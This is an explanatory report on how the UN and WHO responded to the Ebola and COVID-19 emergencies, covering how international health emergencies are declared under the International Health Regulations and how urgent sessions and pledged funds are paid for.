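On 29 August the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wrote to Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, to request a coordinated international response. Four days later MSF's president told a meeting at the UN that charities could not contain the epidemic and asked states to send teams, including military ones, trained to handle biological hazards. On 16 September President Barack Obama announced that the United States would send about 3,000 troops to support the response.

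The United States also held the Security Council presidency that month and drafted the resolution, according to The Eagle Online's *Security Council Unanimously Passes Ebola Resolution*. On 18 September the Council heard from Ban, MSF, the head of WHO and the UN's Ebola coordinator, and adopted resolution 2177 unanimously. This was 41 days after WHO's declaration and 20 days after the three presidents' letter. The resolution had 130 co-sponsors by an Associated Press count reported in KFF's *U.N. Security Council Declares Ebola Threatens International Security*, or 134 according to Scrip's *Ebola*. Either number was a record for the Council.

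The resolution determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). The Council uses this language before it imposes sanctions or authorises force, but here it instead called on states to send medical staff and supplies and to lift the travel restrictions that were isolating the affected countries. Speed mattered because the number of infections was doubling every three weeks and the response might have to grow twentyfold, according to The Scientist's *Ebola Outbreak Threatens World Security*.

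On 17 September 2014, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the General Assembly and the Security Council that he intended to set up an emergency mission on Ebola. The Assembly welcomed the plan on 19 September in resolution 69/1, which it adopted without a vote, and asked UN members and agencies to support the mission. Its regular session had opened three days earlier, so nobody needed to request a special session.

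### The UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response

The UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER) was the first UN mission created for a health emergency. Ban established it on 19 September 2014, the day of the Assembly's resolution. It was headquartered in Accra, Ghana, and had offices in the three worst-affected countries. Its first head was Anthony Banbury, an American UN official with experience running field operations.

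UNMEER's main job was to coordinate the UN agencies, governments and charities that were treating patients and tracing their contacts. It also supplied vehicles and helicopters, and helped to move laboratories and protective equipment. Banbury set a goal, known as 70-70-60, of isolating 70 per cent of patients and safely burying 70 per cent of the dead within 60 days of 1 October. Both measures mattered because the virus spreads through contact with the body fluids of the sick and the dead. By the deadline, Guinea and Liberia had reached the goal for isolation, but Sierra Leone had not.

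The mission closed on 31 July 2015 and handed its remaining work to WHO. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people in all.

Later reviews credited the mission with attracting political attention and money but criticised it as a way of organising a response. WHO commissioned a panel of outside experts, chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of the British charity Oxfam. In July 2015 the panel reported that UNMEER had been less successful at coordination, and advised against creating a full UN mission in future health emergencies. A high-level panel appointed by Ban and chaired by Jakaya Kikwete, the former president of Tanzania, had similar reservations. Staff had to build an organisation from nothing during the crisis, and it was unclear how the mission fitted with the UN's existing system for coordinating humanitarian aid.

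It is also hard to show how much the mission did to end the epidemic. New cases in Liberia peaked around late September, when UNMEER was only just sending its first staff to the region. Communities there had already begun to change how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. Sierra Leone's epidemic didn't peak until November, so international help could more plausibly have made a difference there.

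A fast meeting had produced a new institution within days, but the reviewers thought the UN would have done better to strengthen the ones it had. The UN followed that advice. WHO set up a permanent emergencies programme in 2016, and when a large Ebola outbreak struck eastern Congo two years later, the UN eventually appointed a coordinator to work with WHO and the peacekeepers already there.

### COVID-19: the Security Council's delay

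WHO learned of an unexplained cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019. It declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, when there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China.

The General Assembly adopted resolutions fairly quickly, one on global solidarity on 2 April and another on access to medicines and vaccines on 20 April. Since delegates could not gather, they used a "silence procedure". The Assembly's president circulated a draft decision and gave states at least 72 hours to object. If none did, the draft was adopted. The procedure let the Assembly keep working during lockdown, but it also allowed a single government to block a text.

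The Security Council took longer. On 23 March Guterres appealed for a global ceasefire so that countries at war could concentrate on the virus. France and Tunisia drafted a resolution to support him. China wanted it to mention WHO, but the United States, which accused the agency of helping China conceal the early spread, refused, and the dispute continued through the spring.

On 1 July the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2532. It called for an immediate end to hostilities in the conflicts on the Council's agenda and for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days, with exceptions for operations against certain terrorist groups. The text did not mention WHO. The Council had taken 100 days to endorse the appeal, and some of the early enthusiasm had faded by then. The ELN, a guerrilla group in Colombia, had declared a ceasefire for April but did not renew it.

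### COVID-19: the long road to a special session

Azerbaijan proposed the special session on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries that it chaired at the time. President Ilham Aliyev raised the idea at the group's online summit on 4 May and wrote to Guterres on 13 May. He asked for a session of heads of state and government by videoconference.

The process for convening the COVID-19 special session began under rule 9, the same route Britain used for the first special session in 1947. Guterres sent the proposal to all members on 28 May, 15 days after Aliyev wrote to him, and gave them 30 days to reply. On 30 June he announced that a majority had agreed, and he convened the session for 10 July. The letters appear in the UN General Assembly's *Note by the Secretariat* (2020). Resolution 75/4, which is usually given as the session's legal basis,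 only settled the dates and arrangements.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Begins First Special Session Since 2016 to Discuss COVID-19 Pandemic* treats 10 July as the session's opening, but notes that the format was still unsettled. Nobody gave a speech that day, and the chair of Nigeria's delegation, as temporary president, planned only to send members a letter about next steps. The Assembly's official records date the opening to 14 September, when members first met in person for the session.

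That first meeting lasted 20 minutes. Delegates observed a minute of silence, noted decisions they had already taken by the silence procedure and voted on who would preside after the Assembly's annual change of officers. The vote was 153 to none, with Armenia, Libya and Syria abstaining (UN General Assembly, 2020). Azerbaijan's delegate said more than 29 million people had caught the virus by then.

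The General Assembly did not agree on its special session on COVID-19 until 5 November 2020. Azerbaijan and Canada led the consultations. Bozkir (2020), then the Assembly's president, said in *Statement by H.E. Volkan Bozkir* that the consultations had taken multiple rounds and continued from one regular session into the next. Members adopted resolution 75/4 by 150 votes to none, with Armenia, Israel and the United States abstaining, according to the United Nations.

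The session began its substantive work on 3 December, 308 days after WHO's declaration and 204 days after Aliyev's letter. Three causes of the delay stand out in the records, though exactly how many weeks each added is unknown.

The General Assembly had no agreed way to hold a formal meeting online, as Guterres warned members on 28 May and 30 June. Technology was only part of the difficulty, since WHO's assembly had met by video on 18 and 19 May and adopted a resolution on the pandemic. General Assembly members still had to agree on the rules. They eventually let leaders send recorded speeches, which staff played in the hall after a delegate there introduced them. Leaders had already used this method for the General Debate in September, so it could probably have worked for a special session that month too.

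Members also had to settle the presidency, the vice-presidencies, the credentials committee, the agenda and the participation of observers before they turned to the date. Because the officers changed in September, members had to decide some of these matters twice.

The third cause was doubt about whether the session was worth holding. In a letter on 31 August, Armenia asked what the session would add to the meetings already planned for the autumn and warned against duplicating work. The question was reasonable, but Armenia also had a territorial dispute with Azerbaijan, the session's main sponsor. The two countries went to war on 27 September and were still fighting when the Assembly voted on the arrangements in November.

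### A summit without a declaration

Governments spent months negotiating a declaration for the AIDS session. For the COVID-19 session, the draft of resolution 75/4, the UN General Assembly's *Special session of the General Assembly in response to the coronavirus disease* (2020), called only for the Assembly's president to prepare an "informal factual summary" of what speakers said. The summary would not need any government's agreement and could not bind anyone.

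The resolution does not explain this choice, but the reason was probably that a third negotiation on the pandemic would have had little support. Members had already negotiated a long, comprehensive resolution on it, which the Assembly adopted on 11 September, with the United States and Israel voting against. They adopted a second resolution, on health threats, the same day, and several delegations complained about parallel texts. Iran said one comprehensive resolution would have been enough, and Syria objected to the extra work.

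Relations between the United States and China were also very poor. On 14 September, the day of the special session's 20-minute meeting, delegates explained their votes on the second resolution. The American representative blamed China and WHO for failures at the start of the pandemic and rejected the text's references to WHO, from which the United States was withdrawing. The United Nations' *General Assembly Hears Calls for More Multilateral Cooperation* reports that China's representative accused the United States of spreading a "political virus". To avoid opposition from either government, a declaration on the pandemic would have had to say very little about WHO, the agency in charge of the response.

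The meeting therefore consisted of speeches and panels. Bozkir opened it by calling it an "overdue" moment of reckoning. Guterres said that WHO had provided guidance from the start and that many countries had ignored it. He could have made the same complaint in April. He also asked for more money for vaccines, tests and treatments. On the second day, experts led three panels, reporting on vaccine development and warning of famine. The disease was killing about 70,000 people a week, according to the United Nations' *Amid Threat of Catastrophic Global Famine, COVID-19 Response Must Prioritize Food Security*.

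Britain had authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine the day before the session began. By then, rich countries had bought large quantities of vaccine in advance, and COVAX, the international scheme to share doses, had been operating for months. Pakistan's representative warned that these purchase agreements must not undermine fair distribution. A meeting in May or June could have raised the issue before governments signed many of the contracts, though they might have signed them anyway.

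Few later decisions resulted from the session. In the following days, the Assembly made 27 December the International Day of Epidemic Preparedness, but in its regular session and on a proposal introduced by Viet Nam. Aliyev had asked mainly for a chance to hear first-hand what countries needed and to mobilise support. The session provided the first, late in the year, and gave smaller states a platform they would not have had at a meeting of the major economies. It closed on 14 December.

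### Why Ebola moved faster

The table shows the number of days from an official warning, and from the first clear request, to each meeting or resolution. The starting points are not perfectly comparable. WHO's current emergency declaration system did not exist in 2000, so the AIDS row starts with the Security Council's debate. Counting Ebola from the March 2014 announcement would give 179 days instead of 41.

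| Case | Warning | Request or first decision | UN action | Days from warning | Days from request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS, special session | 10 January 2000 | 5 September 2000 | 25 June 2001 | 532 | 293 |
| Ebola, Security Council resolution | 8 August 2014 | 29 August 2014 | 18 September 2014 | 41 | 20 |
| COVID-19, Security Council resolution | 30 January 2020 | 23 March 2020 | 1 July 2020 | 153 | 100 |
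| COVID-19, special session | 30 January 2020 | 13 May 2020 | 3 December 2020 | 308 | 204 |

Agreement among the major powers explains part of the pattern. No permanent member of the Security Council had a reason to obstruct the Ebola resolution, because none was accused of causing or hiding the outbreak. On COVID-19, the United States and China argued over a reference to WHO, and the Council could not act until they found wording that avoided it.

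The explanation works less well for the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The AIDS session had 97 sponsors and no opponents, yet it opened almost eight months after the Assembly set the date. In September 2020 the United States and China both voted for the decision on the COVID-19 session's officers, and the American abstention in November could not have stopped the meeting. Their quarrel probably reduced the session's substance more than it delayed the session.

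The other likely explanation is that the Ebola resolution made specific requests that states could grant. It asked for doctors, supplies and open borders, and a government could offer any of these within days. Aliyev's letter asked for solidarity and information, which gave governments nothing definite to grant or refuse, and the COVID-19 session ended without a decision. The AIDS session also had specific aims, and its outcome was the most detailed of the three as a result. But those aims also made it slower, because governments needed months to negotiate the targets and wording.

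A clear request seems to help a meeting produce a result, but doesn't guarantee a quick one. Guterres's ceasefire appeal asked for something definite, and resolution 2532 even specified how many days the ceasefire should last, but the Security Council took 100 days to agree.

Neither explanation accounts for the type of meeting, which may matter as much as both. The Ebola resolutions came from two bodies that were already sitting, and ambassadors could vote on them. The AIDS and COVID-19 sessions were separate events for heads of state, with speakers' lists, accreditation rules and dates to negotiate. The Assembly adopted its first COVID-19 resolution through ambassadors, under a silence procedure, 63 days after WHO's declaration. The COVID-19 summit opened 308 days after the declaration.

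Three epidemics are too few to separate the effects of these causes, especially since the Ebola response had all the advantages at once. The outbreak was also concentrated in three countries whose governments wanted help, and the states with doctors and aircraft to spare were not fighting Ebola at home. Still, the three cases give governments a practical reason to take an urgent request to a body already in session, with a draft resolution ready, and to save a summit for commitments that need months of negotiation.

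## What sets off an international health emergency, and how reliable is the alarm?

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern. The rules for that decision are in the International Health Regulations, which WHO's members adopted in 2005 and which took effect in 2007. The regulations bind nearly every state but contain no penalties, so a government that reports an outbreak late risks little more than criticism.

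A declaration is a warning to every government at once, in a form that is hard to ignore, and it comes with official advice on what to do. It does not convene the General Assembly or the Security Council. The UN meetings on Ebola and COVID-19 all needed separate decisions by states. A declaration also does not release large sums of money by itself. Three days after WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in Congo and Uganda in May 2026, the Director-General had approved a total of $3.9 million from the agency's contingency fund, according to WHO (2026).

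### From a local clinic to Geneva

The process starts inside a country. When a clinic or laboratory reports something worrying, national officials have 48 hours to assess it with a questionnaire in Annex 2 of the Regulations. WHO's *Reporting events* lists its four questions, which ask whether:

- the event is doing serious harm to public health
- it is unusual, or nobody expected it
- the disease could well spread to other countries
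- other governments could well restrict travel or trade because of it

A state must notify WHO if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. It must also report a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza, whatever the answers. An outbreak can be notifiable even if its cause is unknown.

The state then has 24 hours from the assessment to notify WHO through its National Focal Point, an office that must be reachable at all times. Under UKHSA's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, Britain's focal point writes the notification with disease specialists, but the health ministry has to sign it off. That requirement could delay the notification, because a ministry has reasons to hesitate that a laboratory does not.

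The two deadlines add up to three days, but the second starts only when officials finish their assessment, so a slow or reluctant government can take longer without obviously breaking the rule on notification. In talks on amending the Regulations, India, New Zealand and the United States proposed adding the 48-hour limit to the article on notification itself (WHO, 2023), but the version that states adopted in 2024 leaves it out of that article.

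WHO can use press articles, messages from doctors or any other unofficial report without waiting for a government to come forward, and then ask the state to verify it. The state must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the state turns down WHO's offer of help and the risk is serious enough, WHO can share what it knows with other governments.

WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a local health authority's website. It asked China for information on 1 January 2020 and received some on 3 January. WHO had no right to send its own investigators without China's consent, and it still has no such right in any country.

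### Ebola in Congo, May 2026

On 5 May 2026 WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in north-eastern Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. The outbreak notice from WHO (2026) gives enough detail to apply the four questions to this case.

The impact was serious from the start, and by 15 May officials had counted 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths. The event was also unusual, even for a country that had had 16 Ebola outbreaks since 1976, because tests on 15 May identified the Bundibugyo virus, a rare species with no licensed vaccine or treatment. The risk of international spread was clear, since miners and traders move constantly between the area and Uganda, which confirmed two imported cases in its capital, Kampala, on 15 and 16 May. Travel restrictions were likely after any announcement of Ebola, and the United States soon barred citizens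 of both countries from entering.

All four answers were therefore yes by the middle of May. The first two were arguably yes on 5 May, when nobody knew the cause, and two are enough. Yet on 16 May, when WHO had the laboratory results and was about to declare an emergency, it was still following up with the Congolese and Ugandan focal points about the official notification. In this case the formal notification mattered less than WHO's informal contact with the two governments.

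The longer delay came before anyone could answer the questions. The first known patient fell ill on 24 April, three weeks before the laboratory confirmation, and a WHO specialist thought the outbreak had probably begun a couple of months earlier. Anderson (2026) gives several reasons in *WHO*, an article for the news site Health Policy Watch. Early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid, which are common in the area. Fighting had driven health workers from their clinics. The usual Ebola test detects a different species of the virus, so the first 20 samples came back negative, and the only Congolese laboratory that could identify Bundibugyo was 1,700 kilometres away in Kinshasa. Jean Kaseya, who heads the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), said the slow detection had given the virus time to spread, according to PBS's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo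 and Uganda a global health emergency*.

Most outbreaks are less clear-cut than this one, and officials in different countries can reasonably answer the questions differently. In 2009, researchers sent ten invented outbreaks to the focal points of 193 countries, and about three-quarters replied. *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (Haustein and colleagues, 2011) compared their answers with those of an expert panel. A median of 82 per cent of focal points agreed with the panel on the five events it would have reported, but only 51 per cent agreed on the five it would not have reported.

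Annex 2 therefore seems to produce too many reports more often than too few, which is the safer error for a first warning. But the exercise was on paper, so no official had to worry about cancelled flights or objections from a trade minister. Those worries make real governments less willing to report.

### The committee and the Director-General

Once WHO has the information, the Director-General normally convenes an Emergency Committee. Its members are outside specialists from a standing list, usually including one nominated by the affected country. That country also presents its view of the outbreak. The committee then gives advice, which the Director-General can reject.

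The legal test differs from the four questions in Annex 2. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) contains the current definition. The event must be extraordinary, put other states at risk through the international spread of disease, and "potentially" require a coordinated international response. The definition does not include travel and trade restrictions, although the Director-General must consider the risk of interference with international traffic.

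On Sunday 17 May 2026, two days after laboratory confirmation of Ebola, the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency after consulting the health ministers of Congo and Uganda. It was the first time a Director-General had done so before a committee met. WHO's statement, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about how many people had the disease. It nevertheless concluded that the outbreak was probably much larger than reported, partly because eight of the first 13 samples analysed in Kinshasa had tested positive. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the declaration.

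In the last step, WHO issues temporary recommendations, which are not binding and lapse after three months unless WHO renews them. In its Ebola recommendations, issued on 22 May, WHO asked Congo and Uganda to report cases to it every day, keep up-to-date lists of patients' contacts and follow each contact for 21 days (WHO, 2026). WHO had already advised other countries to keep their borders open.

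A country that wants stricter measures can adopt them. The Regulations require it to choose the least restrictive option that gives the same protection, and to tell WHO within 48 hours about any measure that significantly interferes with traffic, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026). It must also give its scientific reasons, but WHO cannot overrule its decision.

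### Late alarms and a disputed one

The table lists the declarations from 2009 to May 2026. None came in 2025, although the second mpox emergency lasted until that September.

| Event | Declared | The committee's advice |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | In favour at its first meeting |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | In favour at its first meeting |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | In favour at its first meeting |
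| Zika | 1 February 2016 | In favour at its first meeting |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 17 July 2019 | Against at three meetings, then in favour |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | Divided on 22 and 23 January, in favour a week later |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | Against in June, no consensus in July |
| Mpox | 14 August 2024 | In favour at its first meeting |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | In favour, two days after the declaration |

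The 2014 declaration on Ebola came 138 days after WHO had announced the outbreak in Guinea. WHO did not convene the committee until 6 August, so the committee was not to blame for the delay. By that date the affected countries had reported about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths. In 2015 the Associated Press published internal emails showing that WHO officials had considered a declaration in early June. They had worried that it could anger the governments concerned, damage their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. Barbara Stocking's panel of outside experts called the delay unjustifiable.

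Five years later, the committee itself held back, meeting three times on the Ebola epidemic in eastern Congo without recommending a declaration. By the third meeting, in June 2019, the virus had just crossed into Uganda. The members accepted that the event was extraordinary and could spread between countries, but they thought formal recommendations would not improve the response. Under the Regulations, however, the test is whether the event meets the definition, not whether a declaration would be useful. The committee's position is defensible, since a declaration that brings border closures and no extra help may do harm. But a committee that weighs such consequences is giving political advice, and outsiders can no longer tell whether a decision not to recommend a declaration means the outbreak is under control.

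The committee split almost evenly over COVID-19 when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020. Some members thought there were too few cases outside China, and the committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. Tedros did not declare an emergency until 30 January, when the committee met again and supported a declaration. Over that week, WHO's count of confirmed cases rose from about 580 to about 7,800.

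The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reviewed these events at the request of WHO's members. Its chairs were Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. In May 2021 the panel concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January. It criticized governments more strongly, because most did little in February even after the emergency had been declared. An earlier declaration would have given them eight more days, but their inaction in February suggests that many would not have used the extra time.

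In July 2022 the committee split over mpox, a viral disease that causes fever and painful sores, with nine members against declaring an emergency and six in favor. The opponents pointed out that most cases were mild and concentrated among men who have sex with men, and some feared that a declaration would increase stigma. The supporters replied that the disease was spreading in new ways in dozens of countries. More than 16,000 cases and five deaths had been reported when Tedros declared an emergency, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's backing. He acted within his powers, and few governments objected.

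In *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency of International Concern Designations*, Mullen and colleagues (2020) checked 66 committee statements on nine events to see whether the committees applied the legal definition of an emergency consistently. The committees' use of the criteria was often vague and inconsistent, and many statements did not explain which criteria the event had met. The study covers only what the committees published, so their private discussions may have been more careful, but health ministers elsewhere had only the statements to rely on.

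WHO has also faced criticism for overreacting. It declared an emergency over H1N1 influenza within days of learning about the outbreaks in Mexico and the United States, and the pandemic turned out milder than many feared. Critics at the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, accused it of exaggerating the danger and suggested that vaccine manufacturers had influenced it. In 2011, a review committee under Harvey Fineberg, an American public health specialist, found no evidence of such influence, but it criticised WHO for keeping the names of Emergency Committee members secret during the pandemic, and WHO now publishes those names.

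The serious errors since then have mostly been delays. Researchers can't put a single figure on reliability until they agree on when each declaration was due.

### The cost of reporting

A country that reports an outbreak promptly can lose trade and tourists within hours, while most of the benefit goes to its neighbours. To prevent these losses, the Regulations discourage other states from imposing unnecessary restrictions, but many impose them anyway. The Stocking panel found that nearly a quarter of WHO's members had adopted travel bans or similar measures against WHO's advice during the West African epidemic. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days Britain, the United States and the European Union had restricted travel from southern Africa.

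The pattern has continued in 2026. WHO had warned that border closures would push travellers towards unmonitored crossings and make the virus harder to track. In November, Tedros said that some countries still had blanket travel restrictions and that these discouraged others from reporting outbreaks quickly, according to RTTNews' *Ebola Cases More Than Double In 3 Months In DR Congo* (2026). He cannot lift the restrictions or compensate Congo for its losses.

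The harm a country risks by reporting an outbreak also explains some of the political pressure on WHO. It depends on the affected government for access, samples and case numbers, so its officials have a reason to avoid quarrelling with that government in public. After the 2026 declaration, the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said WHO had been "a little late" to identify the outbreak. Tedros replied that Rubio might not understand how the Regulations work, since WHO supports national surveillance and does not replace it. Tedros described the rules correctly, but his answer also implies that WHO can seldom raise an alarm before somebody in the affected country notices the problem.

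### One level of alarm

Until 2025 the Regulations offered only two official states, emergency and no emergency. This was a problem in January 2020, when some committee members wanted to warn governments about COVID-19 without declaring an emergency. An all-or-nothing system makes delay more likely because each decision seems momentous. It also gives the same label to very different dangers. Polio has been an international emergency since 2014, and for more than three years COVID-19, which killed millions of people, had the same status.

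A committee that reviewed the Regulations after COVID-19 suggested an intermediate warning for events that fall short of a full emergency. WHO could issue it earlier and with less disruption. The risk is that governments would treat the lower warning as a reason to wait. WHO already publishes outbreak notices and risk assessments, and many governments paid little attention to them in January 2020.

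Regional alarms are another partial remedy. Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, declared mpox a continental emergency on 13 August 2024, one day before WHO declared it an international one.

### The 2024 amendments

On 1 June 2024 WHO's members adopted a package of amendments to the Regulations. The most prominent is a new top level, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an event must already be a public health emergency of international concern, and a communicable disease must be its cause. It must also meet four further conditions:

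- wide geographical spread to and within several states, or a high risk of it
- more patients than those states' health systems can handle, or a high risk of this
- substantial social or economic disruption, including to travel and trade, or a high risk of it
- a need for rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society

The new definition repeats the phrase "high risk", so WHO could declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals fill up. Clark called the definition "excellent" and urged governments to pay for the amendments, according to Health Policy Watch's *The world has won*.

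The new level addresses only part of the criticism, because after COVID-19 critics mainly wanted a lower level of alarm, and the amendments added a higher one. Its direct effects are also modest, since declaring a pandemic emergency does not convene a UN meeting and WHO's recommendations remain non-binding. A separate Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025 but which is not yet in force, would give the declaration more practical effect by linking it to vaccine sharing.

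Other amendments set up a committee of states to oversee implementation and require each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. A Coordinating Financial Mechanism is meant to help poorer countries find money for laboratories and surveillance. *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), a study from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, welcomes the attention to fair access to medicines but notes that WHO has limited authority to bring it about. None of these changes protects a country's exports after it reports an outbreak.

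Amendments to the Regulations take effect automatically for every state that does not reject them in time. Most states had until 19 July 2025 to do so, and the new rules applied to them from 19 September 2025. A few states that had not accepted an earlier change to the timetable had until 19 March 2026 to object, with effect from 19 September 2026, according to a circular from WHO (2024). The Council of the EU (2025) had invited member states to accept the amendments without reservations in areas covered by EU rules, but Italy rejected them.

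The United States also rejected the new rules on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. The health department argued that they would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. The text does not support this, since it defines temporary recommendations as "non-binding advice". The United States then left WHO in January 2026, and it is unclear how far even the older version of the Regulations still binds the country. American laboratories and health officials can still share information with WHO, but WHO can no longer rely on them to do so.

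The 2026 Ebola epidemic is the first real test of the two-level system. Tedros and the committee decided in May that it was not a pandemic emergency, and the committee reaffirmed this in August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). By 17 November Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths. Kenya and Nigeria had also reported cases, but no new ones since early that month, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). On 18 November WHO kept the emergency in force and named insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. WHO had declared the emergency within two days of the laboratory result, far faster than in 2014, but fighting still obstructed health workers.

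## Who pays for urgent sessions, and do the pledges arrive?

Governments pay for urgent UN sessions and nearly everything that follows from them, through compulsory dues and voluntary pledges. The dues cover the meeting and usually any office it creates. The pledges cover most of the response, such as doctors, vaccines and food. A few funds also hold money collected before a crisis, which officials can spend while they wait for the pledges.

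### The cost of a meeting and its mandates

Rule 153 of the General Assembly's rules of procedure requires UN officials to tell members how much a resolution would cost before they vote on it. This estimate is called a statement of programme budget implications. An advisory committee of financial experts examines it. The Fifth Committee, a budget committee on which every member sits, then reports how the proposal would affect the UN's budget.

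The procedure rarely stops a meeting, because meetings are cheap. The estimate for the AIDS session was about $1.6 million, compared with a UN budget of more than $1 billion a year. A new institution costs far more. In October 2014 the Assembly authorised about $50 million for the first months of UNMEER, the Ebola mission, which had already begun work. The Secretary-General can commit up to $8 million a year on his own authority for unforeseen peace and security costs, and more if the advisory committee agrees.

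Once the Assembly approves a cost, members pay it through assessed contributions, which are compulsory shares of the budget based mainly on national income. The United States owes 22 per cent, China about 20 per cent and the poorest members 0.001 per cent each. Most of the UN's humanitarian and development work is funded by voluntary contributions, where each government chooses how much to give and for what purpose.

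Compulsory dues should be the more reliable source, but the UN has little power to collect them. A member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the Assembly, but paying a few months late carries no penalty. By the end of 2025, members owed about $1.6 billion to the regular budget, roughly twice as much as a year earlier. The United States had paid nothing towards the 2025 budget.

In January 2026 Guterres warned that the UN could run out of cash by July. He also complained about a rule that required the UN to credit members with unspent money, even when it was unspent because members had never paid it. The UN was still operating in the autumn, but the Assembly had approved a 2026 budget of $3.45 billion, about 7 per cent less than the year before, and a cut of roughly 2,900 posts.

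Such a shortage can stop a mandate that states have already voted for. The Human Rights Council held a special session on eastern Congo in February 2025 and created a commission of inquiry. Months later the commission had not started work, because the UN could not pay for its staff.

Sponsors who expect an argument about money often write that officials should carry out a resolution "within existing resources". The phrase reassures governments that do not want to pay more, but it means officials must take the money from other work, which is hard while they are cutting posts. The UN's new AI bodies started under these conditions. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, a month after the Assembly created the Scientific Panel, Guterres asked members to give the panel the resources for timely assessments, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and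 international peace and security* (2025).

### AIDS: a target met and a fund that lasted

UNAIDS estimated that about $8.3 billion was available for AIDS in poorer countries in 2005, up from around $1.6 billion in 2001. The 2005 total met the AIDS declaration's target of $7 billion to $10 billion a year.

This is weaker evidence of kept promises than it looks. The target counted money from every source, including the affected countries' own budgets, and no donor had promised a particular share. Much of the increase came from the American aid programme. The epidemic had also outgrown the target, and UNAIDS estimated that about $15 billion would be needed in 2006.

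The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began with much less than its supporters wanted. In April 2001 Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, called for a "war chest" of $7 billion to $10 billion a year. When the fund opened the following January, donors had pledged about $2 billion in total. But the fund kept growing, and by mid-2025 it had paid out more than $65 billion, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

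Three things helped turn pledges into payments. The fund asks for money every three years at a public conference, so a donor that has not paid its last pledge has to meet the other donors in public. It also links its grants to results, which ministers can report to their parliaments. The United States Congress limited the American share to a third of the total, so other governments knew their contributions would bring in American money.

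Even this fund cannot rely on its pledges. In 2025 it cut $1.43 billion from grants it had awarded because it no longer expected enough of the money promised in 2022 to arrive in time. At its next conference that November, donors pledged $11.3 billion against a target of $18 billion, although a few other donors had yet to announce their pledges.

### Ebola: money after the peak

On 16 September 2014 the UN asked for $988 million to fight Ebola in West Africa over six months. Ban Ki-moon also opened a trust fund that the UN's Ebola mission, UNMEER, could spend where the need was greatest, and hoped to raise $1 billion for it. A month later governments had promised the trust fund about $20 million, but it had received only $100,000, all from Colombia.

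Although the account was nearly empty, donors had by then given several hundred million dollars directly to UN agencies and charities. Governments often prefer this because they can choose the project and take credit for it. A trust fund offers neither advantage, but its manager can move money to a district where cases have suddenly risen. The Ebola trust fund eventually collected more than $160 million, far below Ban's target.

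The larger problem was that donors were slow to pay what they had pledged. Karen Grépin, a health economist, reported in the medical journal *The BMJ* in 2015 that donors had pledged $2.89 billion by the end of 2014 but had paid out only about $1.09 billion.

Money that arrived late also bought less. The American military built 11 treatment units in Liberia, but most opened after new cases there had peaked, and together they treated 28 Ebola patients. The decision to build them was reasonable, because nobody could have known in September how quickly the epidemic would decline, but the same beds would have been far more useful in August.

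### COVID-19: half of what the partnership needed

The Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator (ACT-Accelerator) was a partnership of WHO, other health agencies and foundations. It began in April 2020, more than seven months before the Assembly's special session, and paid for tests, treatments and vaccines, mainly for poorer countries. COVAX, the scheme to share vaccine doses, was its largest part.

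On 4 May 2020 a conference led by the European Commission announced pledges of €7.4 billion for the wider effort. By June 2021 the partnership had commitments of about $18 billion but was still about $17 billion short of what it needed. Donors favoured vaccines over tests and treatments.

The shortfall mattered most in 2020, when rich countries were signing contracts with manufacturers and COVAX had too little cash to compete for early doses. It had hoped to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but did not reach its first billion until January 2022. India, home to COVAX's main supplier, also contributed to the delay by restricting vaccine exports in the spring of 2021. Even with full funding, COVAX would have had to wait for those doses, though it might have ordered more from other factories.

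Donors can make pledges more dependable by making them legally binding. Through the International Finance Facility for Immunization, donors sign binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years to fund Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. The World Bank sells bonds backed by these pledges, Gavi receives the proceeds at once, and the donors' later payments go to the bondholders. The arrangement nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years, according to the United Nations. It suits a long vaccination programme better than a sudden emergency, because a finance ministry is unlikely to sign a 20-year commitment in a week.

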